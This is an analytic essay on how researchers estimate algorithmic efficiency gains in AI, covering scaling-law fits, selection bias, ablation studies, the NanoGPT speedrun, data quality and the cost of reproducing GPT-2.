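A halving time of nine months is much shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute this partly to AlexNet being an easy target. But they found a halving time of 7.7 months even at 60% accuracy, slightly below the roughly 63% they give for AlexNet, so the target cannot explain the whole difference. The choice of models and the method of estimating their compute probably matter too.

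Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the same approach to text. They collected over 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of English text. The usual score for such tests is the loss, L, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word. Their equation was

L = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

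N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The factors q_N and q_D measure how efficiently a model uses its parameters and data. If q_D doubles, half as much data gives the same result. Ho and colleagues let both factors grow exponentially with the calendar year.

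"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year, which later writers usually round to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 5.3×. According to Epoch AI, a recalculation with updated data left the central estimate at 3× but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

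### When laboratories differ in quality

In this equation, every laboratory has equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can badly distort the result. He adds a term, ε, for how far a laboratory is ahead of or behind the average for its year. To keep the algebra short, he considers only the data part of the equation, and takes logarithms:

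ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − βε

Y is the year and Y₀ is the starting year. β measures how much adding data helps, β_year measures how much a later year helps, and the rate of algorithmic progress is β_year / β.

Nobody outside the laboratories can observe ε, so researchers leave it out. This doesn't bias the estimates if the amount of data a laboratory uses is unrelated to the quality of its algorithms. Suppose, however, that two laboratories reach the same loss in the same year, but one uses half the data because its algorithms are twice as good. In the fit, the other laboratory's extra data appears to have no effect, so the estimate of β is too low. Since β is in the denominator, the estimated rate of progress is too high. If the better laboratories use more data instead, the fit attributes their whole advantage to data, and the estimated rate is too low.

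Companies with better algorithms could plausibly have either more data or less. A company that is good at collecting and processing data is probably good at designing algorithms too. But a company with much better algorithms can release the leading model without a huge dataset, and may not bother to build one.

Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that the published rate is too high. β was about 0.37 in experiments that varied the data and kept the algorithm the same, but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. If the experimental value is correct, progress is nine times slower, and the halving time is six years instead of eight months, which would make algorithmic progress slower than Moore's law.

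Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the experiments and the historical data differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap in β and attributed it to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates, in which true progress was 45% a year. The fitted estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories to differ, so they show that the bias can be large but not how large it actually is.

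Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study, has conceded in an essay for Epoch AI that the criticism is potentially devastating. However, Whitfill does not seem to have concluded that progress is nine times slower. Epoch AI lists his later estimate with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, which is again 3× a year (95% interval 2× to 40×). That estimate too relies on published models, so it doesn't resolve his objection. Whitfill would prefer an experiment in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm at random.

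### Lines through the cheapest models

Researchers can also estimate algorithmic progress without a scaling law. They pick a benchmark score and find the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. They plot these models' training compute against their release dates and fit a straight line.

The models in the following example are invented, and all of them reach the chosen score.

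| Model | Release | Training compute, FLOP | Cheapest so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 10^25 | Yes |
| B | July 2024 | 3.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| C | October 2024 | 5 × 10^24 | No |
| D | January 2025 | 10^24 | Yes |

C is excluded because B had already reached the score with less compute. The exponents for A, B and D are 25, 24.5 and 24, which lie on a line that falls by one a year, so the required compute falls tenfold each year.

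Adding model E, which reaches the same score in April 2025 with 10^23 FLOP, raises the estimate from 10× to 29× a year, because the best-fitting line through the four points now falls by 1.46 powers of ten a year. If E's developer did not publish its compute and the true figure was 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the correct estimate would have been 14×. Such errors tend to inflate the estimate, because underestimating a model's compute makes it more likely to count as the lowest-compute model so far.

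An early model trained with unusually high compute raises the estimate just as a late model trained with unusually low compute does. Suppose E never existed, but an inefficient developer had reached the score in October 2023 with 10^26 FLOP. The line through that model, A, B and D also gives 29×. Part of the apparent progress would then be other developers avoiding that developer's inefficiency.

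Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI and his scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. He fitted a separate line for each of several scores. The median line gave 16× a year. A weighted average of the slopes, using weights he chose by judgement, gave 1.76 powers of ten a year, or almost 60×.

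Outliers explain much of the gap between the median of 16× and the average of 60× in the title. Epoch AI points out that the line for one score, 45, implied a fall of about 30,000× a year. A slope that steep raises the average but hardly moves the median, so the 16× is more trustworthy. After considering other evidence, Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

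Ho tried a similar method with other colleagues in 2025, using narrow bands of capability instead of single scores. They found rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, but considered the method unreliable because each line was based on so few models. They cite GPT-5 as a warning. OpenAI released it about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and it performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. The difference in compute reflects differences between the two companies much more than a month of progress, so the inequality between laboratories that Whitfill described is a problem here too.

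### One scale for many benchmarks

Benchmarks wear out quickly. Leading models often get close to a perfect score within a year or two, after which the benchmark cannot tell them apart, and a benchmark hard enough for new models gives old ones a score of zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by fitting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to a single equation:

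score = σ(steepness × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and steepness. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Results from models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one put the two benchmarks on a common scale, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

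Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The constant k is the slope of the capability curve, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

To estimate k, they used only families of models that one developer had trained at different sizes with the same methods and data. This partly answers Whitfill's objection, because algorithm quality should not vary within a family. But they had enough data for only three families, all generations of Meta's LLaMA, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. This gives an estimate of algorithmic progress of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6× a year.

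The slope, k, differs between model families. It gives a rate of 5× for LLaMA and 4× for LLaMA 2, but 20× for LLaMA 3.1, because LLaMA 3.1's capability rose less with compute and so a larger share of overall progress must come from better methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their estimates across all three families range from 1× to 50×.

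They also tried other ways of analysing the data:

| Choice of method | Compute saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6× | 1–50× |
| Models with the highest b, instead of the most capable | 9× | 3–40× |
| Including distilled models | 5× | – |
| k from all models, instead of families | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7–40× |
| Lines through the cheapest models | 10× | 2–400× |

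Taking k from all models gives a low rate because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. A line fitted to old and new models together therefore attributes to compute some of the gains from better methods. The regression on compute and date is supposed to separate the two effects, but compute and methods have risen together so closely that it can't do so reliably. The central estimates range from about 3× to 20×, even though all of them draw on the same collection of models.

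### Post-training, distillation and tuning to benchmarks

After a language model has learned to predict text in pre-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and to reason through a problem before answering. This second stage is called post-training. The 2024 study of language models covered only pre-training, so it missed any gains from post-training. Recent benchmark scores include those gains, but developers publish little about how much compute post-training uses, so estimates based on these scores may undercount the compute used to train heavily post-trained models. Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer, which measures of training compute do not include.

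Direct evidence on post-training is limited. Epoch AI lists savings of 5× to 30× for individual techniques, and roughly 10× for early reasoning models on two benchmarks of science and mathematics. These are one-off gains, and nobody knows how often developers find new ones. The only annual rate on the list is Anthropic's informal figure of 3×, for which the company gave no reasoning.

Distillation causes a similar undercount, because the compute recorded for a distilled model leaves out the training of the larger model it learned from. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from its main estimate, and including them changed the rate only from 6× to 5×. That is mildly reassuring, but laboratories often do not disclose whether they used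 distillation, so the main estimate probably still included some distilled models.

Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would raise scores without improving the models much for other purposes. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing two groups of benchmarks from 2024 and later: nine for which leading laboratories had published their own results, and ten for which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

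With k at 0.168, those 0.12 units correspond to about a factor of two in compute. Even if tuning had helped only the newest models, it would have doubled the total saving measured over several years, not the saving in each year, so it can't account for most of a sixfold annual gain. The test is weak, though, because it compares only 19 benchmarks and a laboratory can tune a model for a benchmark without publishing the result. Ho thinks tuning should make people slightly more sceptical of fast estimates.

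### Catching up and reaching new capabilities

"Algorithmic progress" can mean two things, which MIRI calls catch-up progress and progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is how quickly the cost of a capability falls after a developer first achieves it. Progress at the frontier is how far better methods raise the highest capability that developers can reach with their available compute.

Catch-up is easier to measure than progress at the frontier, because measuring it requires only release dates, scores and training compute. Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study and Scher's lines both measure catch-up. Measuring progress at the frontier requires a comparison with something that never happened, such as a developer in 2012 scaling up that year's methods until they matched a 2018 model.

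The two rates can differ in either direction. Later developers have some advantages, since they know the capability is possible and can often train on the outputs of the model that reached it first. This distillation saves them resources, so estimates that exclude it would understate how quickly they catch up.

But a measure of catch-up also leaves out the largest gains. Hernandez and Brown started counting when AlexNet appeared, so their 44× excludes whatever compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an older game-playing system, to match AlphaGo at the board game Go could easily have taken at least 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute. Nobody would pay for that experiment, so the saving is not measured. They therefore considered 44× a likely underestimate of progress in image classification.

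The 2025 estimate of 6× comes closer to measuring the frontier because it tracks b among the most capable models at each date. Ho and colleagues calculate that better methods alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, a little over a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The frontier actually rose by about 0.55 units a year, and growing compute accounted for much of the difference.

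The distinction matters to regulators because it determines which rate they should use. If catch-up progress is 10× a year, a dangerous capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^24 two years later, which far more organisations can afford. At 3× a year, it would still take about 10^25. Neither rate can be used to predict when a developer will first reach the next dangerous capability.

### The best guess in 2026

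In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho estimated algorithmic progress at about 10× a year, counting all training compute, including post-training. His 80% interval was 2× to 50×, and he admitted that his answer might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Models covered | Compute saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image classifiers, from 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
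| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, 2023–2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI, median line | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16× | – |
| MIRI, overall judgement | Recent models and other studies | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's judgement | Recent models and other studies | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges for the two judgements are 80% intervals. The others are 95% intervals or, for the 2025 study, the spread across model families.

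Ho's main argument is that different methods all show a severalfold saving each year, which he doubts is a coincidence. He also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about the same compute to train. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the difference implies progress of 2× to 5× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes a price-based estimate of 3× a year and a 2025 guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

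This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent. Scher and Ho both used Epoch AI's compute figures for many of the same models, and both lacked data on post-training. The evidence for progress of at least 2× a year is fairly strong, but the case for 10× rather than 3× depends mostly on benchmark scores from 2023 to 2025. Developers began to rely on reasoning and distillation in that period, and its compute figures are the least reliable.

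No later estimate has replaced these. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which collects the organisation's work on the subject, lists several studies published after February 2026, the latest on 16 September, but none gives a new annual rate. The existing estimates therefore do not cover the leading models of 2026.

Ho finds his best guess of 10× a year hard to reconcile with how little the models seem to have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times as efficient. Even at 3× a year, the gain would be about 700-fold. Yet the two models look broadly alike, despite differing in several parts of their design. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from a few methods that save more as developers use more compute.

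## What the measured efficiency gains consist of

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on small language models to find out what produced a gain in compute efficiency of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, a figure they take from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. In an ablation, researchers take a modern model, put back the older version of one component, and measure how much more compute the model then needs.

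### Replacing one component at a time

Their test model was a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Almost all current language models are transformers, which can use the earlier tokens in a text directly when predicting the next one. The researchers compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every variant could reach.

| Modern component | Older component | Saving |
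|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer's main calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD, an older rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simple way of rescaling values | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Cosine schedule for shrinking the adjustments | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05× |

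These savings do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older components at once. If the separate savings multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Multiplying the savings gives an expected gain of 21.7×, but they measured 7.9×.

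Their explanation is that an old component works worse among modern ones than it did in its original setting, as a Model T engine would in a modern car. Ablating components one by one therefore exaggerates what each contributes. The totals depend somewhat on the method but are below 10× either way. Reading the savings from individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7× for the retro transformer and 5.9× for the LSTM.

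Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other studies for three changes they had not tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brings the total to 76×, but 22,000× is still about 290 times as large.

### Two power laws with different slopes

The ablations used about 10^15 FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues put the compute frontier in 2023 at 1.3 × 10^22, about ten million times as much. To see whether the gains change with scale, they trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the best loss at each compute budget:

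L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the loss assumed to remain even with unlimited compute. For the LSTM, A is 39.7 and α is 0.067. For the modern transformer, A is 86.2 and α is 0.093, so its loss falls faster as compute grows.

The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with C. Setting the two losses equal gives

C′/C = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 9.4 × 10^−6 × C^0.388

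| Transformer's compute, FLOP | Loss above 1.9 | LSTM's compute for the same loss, FLOP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.80 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 15× |
| 10^20 | 1.19 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 540× |

The designs are the same in both rows, but the gain is 36 times as large in the second row because the developer used 10,000 times as much compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

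The formula also gives a gain of 1 at about 10^13 FLOP, so a researcher working at that scale would have had no reason to prefer a transformer. The gains from most other changes do not depend on scale in this way. The retro transformer's α is 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so the two curves are nearly parallel, which suggests that the components in the ablation table save roughly the same proportion of compute at any scale.

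### Dividing compute between parameters and data

Gundlach and colleagues found one other change that matters more at larger scales, which is how developers divide training compute between model size and text. Training compute is six times the product of parameters and tokens, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule in 2020 that put most of any extra compute into parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers should increase parameters and tokens at similar rates.

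At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla team's equation for loss, matching the second model under Kaplan's rule would take more compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule at 3.7×. The same calculation gives about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP and about 7× at 10^23. Unlike the LSTM comparison, these figures were calculated from equations, without new training runs.

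Together, these changes account for most of the total at the 2023 budget:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, under Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. A gain of 3,360× over 11 years is about 2.1× a year, compared with the 2.8× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. The gap between 3,360× and 22,000× is a factor of 6.5, which Gundlach and colleagues suggest could come from better data, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their own exponents. The gap may be larger, because halving the required compute every eight months for 11 years would reduce it by a factor of about 90,000.

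An earlier version of the paper gave a total gain of 6,930×, or 2.23× a year, and later writers often quote its figures. Ho's essay for Epoch AI uses the 2.23× figure, along with a gain of more than 20,000× at 10^23 FLOP.

Developers with little compute gained far less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithmic progress may have amounted to only 20× over a decade. Moore's law, with its two-year doubling, gives 32× over the same period.

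### Progress relative to what?

For these designs, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers training the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with more compute. Its efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, which by the formula above corresponds to compute growing about 3.5-fold a year. Its gain over ordinary transformers is always 2×, so measured progress is 0% a year.

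Both figures are correct, but they have different uses. A forecaster can use the first to see how far developers have moved ahead of LSTMs, which nobody would now use for a leading model. The second is useful to a developer who already has a modern transformer and wants to know how much the method has improved since last year.

Ho's 2024 equation uses one rate of progress for every scale, so when developers train larger transformers, some of the benefit of the earlier switch from LSTMs can appear as new progress.

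*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, uses figures from the paper's earlier version to estimate how large the efficiency gain would have been without larger training runs. The gain was 21,400× with compute rising as it did, but only 155× with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, and nearly all of the 155× came from replacing LSTMs. Forethought spreads the 155× over 2017 to 2025 and gets a doubling time of about 13 months. In a later essay, Gundlach spreads it over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58× a year, a doubling time of about 18 months.

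The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies that find gains larger than 2×, one estimating 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20. In both, the gain grows with compute, but the estimates disagree too much to give a reliable exponent. If the gain grows with compute, the mixture-of-experts models in the example would show some progress even against ordinary transformers.

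### The extrapolation to large models

The 3,360× figure is much less certain than the small-scale measurements behind it. Ho notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, while the extrapolation in the earlier version reached 10^23. He warns that the relationship between gains and scale might be different at larger scales.

The LSTM curve is extrapolated even further than the transformer curve. By the paper's figures, an LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP to match a transformer trained under the Chinchilla rule with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 10^8 times the compute of the largest LSTM experiment, and nobody knows whether LSTMs would keep following the same trend at that scale.

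A small error in slope makes a large difference over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value. The total gain then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they kept the coefficient A fixed instead, the gain ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but those curves no longer match the measured losses. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain. The conclusion that a few changes dominate is therefore better supported than any particular total.

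The LSTMs may also have been badly tuned. Developers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tried a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse than the one-layer version at every scale. They also cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs in models of speech, and a study of machine translation, which found that designs with and without LSTM components improved at similar rates with more data. There is good evidence for a steeper transformer curve at small scales, but its exact slope at large scales is still a guess.

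### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, provides evidence from models about 35 times as large as those in the ablations. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs and try to train a small language model as quickly as possible to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The model can use at most about 124 million parameters per token. Contestants document every record, so researchers can see which changes saved time.

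Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used AI models to classify the changes and estimate how many tokens and operations each record needed. Changes to the model's design contributed most. Of the roughly 30× total gain, only about 1.1× came from doing the same operations faster, for example by raising utilisation or using shorter number formats. The rest came from needing fewer operations. However, the starting program already used well-optimised software, so faster execution may have contributed more before 2024.

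Gundlach estimates the rate of progress at about 1.6× a year, very close to the 1.58× he calculates from the earlier paper for models trained with 10^18 FLOP. But this agreement depends heavily on the period he chose. He treats the contest as a stand-in for progress on models like GPT-2 from 2019 to 2026, so he spreads the 30× gain over seven years. Over the roughly two years of the contest, the same gain would be more than 5× a year. The longer period is easier to defend because contestants could use ideas published since 2019.

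The two sources also give different results for the years they share. The paper's experiments imply a gain of 2.85× from 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only for this contest or at this size, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some are unlikely to work for larger models. In tests, the gains at 1.5 billion parameters were only slightly smaller than those at 124 million, which suggests that most of the tricks still work after at least a tenfold increase in size. The speedrun's rules exclude better data and much larger training runs, so it cannot measure what either contributes.

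### How much comes from better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that researchers have mistaken better data for better algorithms. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he considers far more capable than Meta's older Llama 2 but almost identical in design and training method. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic text, which other models had generated to teach mathematics, programming and the kinds of question that appear in benchmarks.

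Millidge also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from AI laboratories. This shows that laboratories value data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves them. The Qwen3 example is also imperfect, because Qwen3 had more data as well as better data. Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and proposes settling the matter by training old and new designs on old and new datasets, using the same compute each time.

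Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of this experiment. They chose a publicly known training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a collection of pages that a trained classifier selected as useful from a much larger web crawl. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

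Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of their sum. But the savings overlap. If they were independent, they would multiply to 44×, whereas Patel and Han report a rate of 1.57× a year for changing both at once, which compounds to only about 15×. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap between components of a model.

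The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because those sources help little with everyday multiple-choice questions. A programming test could have ranked the datasets differently. Patel and Han also did only limited tuning of their training settings, which makes the factor for recipes especially uncertain.

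They doubt that the result carries over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so a developer must choose its training text carefully, while a large one can learn from a mixture of good and bad text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to repeat it many times. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, data filtering differs from the transformer, whose benefit grows with compute.

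Evidence from somewhat larger models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold saving for their own new dataset, but most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

Gundlach argues that some of the gains that seem to come from better data come from using data better. The programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model that matched GPT-2 Small's score on one benchmark with fewer than 10 billion tokens of filtered educational text, about a tenth of what the original model probably used. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. Gundlach guesses that better quality alone, with the amount of data held fixed, saved a factor of two to four. He is more convinced that better data explains the gains on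 specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary web text, and the 22,000× efficiency gain they set out to explain is also based on text prediction. Training a model on worked mathematics problems may greatly improve its score on a mathematics benchmark while doing little for its predictions of web text. Scale-dependent designs can therefore explain most of the improvement in text prediction even if better data explains most of the gain in benchmark scores.

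Ho is not sure that either data or scale-dependent methods fully explain the measured gains. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found rapid progress, which suggests that data is not the whole explanation. He also notes that models improved over the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, and scale-dependent methods cannot explain that improvement.

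### Gains that do not fit one number

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress into five kinds. The first is improvement in the learning algorithm itself. He estimates that such improvements, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He reaches that figure by allowing up to 3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2× for methods they left out.

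His second kind is methods that let models handle long texts, mostly by reducing the memory they need. He considers these very important but has no figure for them. The third is optimisations for particular hardware, which can save a lot at first but cannot continue indefinitely, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. The fourth is better data. In his rough breakdown of the falling cost of training a GPT-2-level model, better data contributes 8× and learning algorithms contribute 5×.

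The fifth kind covers changes that he thinks are poorly described as efficiency, such as training models to reason before answering. Forethought suspects that the gain from this training also depends on scale, because the training rewards correct answers, and a model too weak to produce any earns no reward. Nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute.

Byrnes has no experience of training language models, and his figure for learning algorithms relies heavily on the work of Gundlach and colleagues, so it is not independent support for their result. His breakdown is still useful for spotting double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software to bring it back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who calculates its training compute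 from the number of chips and a utilisation of 60% has already counted that gain as compute.

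## Separating hardware, algorithms and pricing in a fall in cost

The cost of training a model depends on how much arithmetic the job takes and how cheaply the developer can get it done:

cost = operations / (peak FLOP per dollar × utilisation)

Peak FLOP per dollar is the number of operations a chip would perform at its rated speed in the time a dollar rents it. The cost of a computing job falls if the job needs fewer operations, if a dollar buys more peak FLOP, or if the developer keeps the chips busier. These three improvements multiply to give the total fall. The price customers pay an AI company for answers also includes its profit margin, which adds a fourth factor.

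Analysts rarely know all of these factors. They usually estimate the ones they can and attribute the rest of the fall in cost to the last one, so the estimate for that factor includes the errors in all the others.

### The cost of training GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. Andrej Karpathy puts the cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* cites a Reddit thread and a model card on the website Hugging Face as his sources, so the figure is second-hand. In 2024 Karpathy reproduced the model for $672, a 64-fold fall in cost, using eight H100 GPUs for 24 hours.

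The Tom's Hardware article *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* credits most of the saving to newer hardware, because the hourly bill fell from $256 to $28, a factor of 9.1. The shorter run accounts for the remaining factor of 7. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't separate the causes, because the hourly bill also depends on how many GPUs are used. If Karpathy had used four H100s for 48 hours, the total would still have been $672, but the hourly bill would have fallen 18-fold.

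Gundlach compares peak speed per dollar instead. He lists 420 TFLOP/s for a TPU v3 device at $8 an hour and 1,979 TFLOP/s for an H100 at $3.44, an 11× improvement that he rounds to 10×. He also estimates that Karpathy needed about a third as many operations as OpenAI, because Karpathy trained on fewer than 30 billion tokens and OpenAI probably used about 100 billion. Dividing $50,000, the top of Gundlach's range for the 2019 cost, by 10 and by 3 gives about $1,670. The actual cost was $672, and Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of roughly 2.25 to better utilisation and other savings that do not reduce the number of operations.

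That remainder depends on two uncertain assumptions. The H100's dense 16-bit speed is about 1,000 TFLOP/s, so the figure of 1,979 applies only to 8-bit numbers or to a model with half its weights set to zero. If Karpathy trained with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the hardware factor is about 5.5. The number of tokens OpenAI used is also uncertain, because it never published how many passes it made through its data. Gundlach assumes 10 passes, while Epoch AI's notes on the model mention claims of 12, 20 and 100.

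| Assumptions | Hardware | Fewer operations | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 in 2019 | 10 | 3 | 2.5 |
| $43,000 in 2019 | 10 | 3 | 2.1 |
| $43,000, dense 16-bit speed | 5.5 | 3 | 3.9 |
| $43,000, 20 passes | 10 | 7 | 0.9 |
| $43,000, dense 16-bit speed and 20 passes | 5.5 | 7 | 1.7 |

Gundlach rejects the figure of 20 passes because it puts the remainder below 1, which would mean that developers had become worse at using their chips. But the last row shows that the remainder is no longer below 1 when the dense speed is used.

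Utilisation provides a separate check on the table. At peak speed, 32 TPU v3 devices could do 8.1 × 10^21 operations in a week. Training on 100 billion tokens takes 9 × 10^20, so OpenAI's utilisation would have been only 11%. With 20 passes it would have been 24%, which is closer to normal. A hundred passes would have required 118%, which is impossible if the record of the hardware is right. Utilisation in Karpathy's run was about 39%, measured against the dense speed. The last row of the table therefore looks the most plausible. In that row, hardware accounts for 41% of the saving on a logarithmic scale, compared with 55% in the second row.

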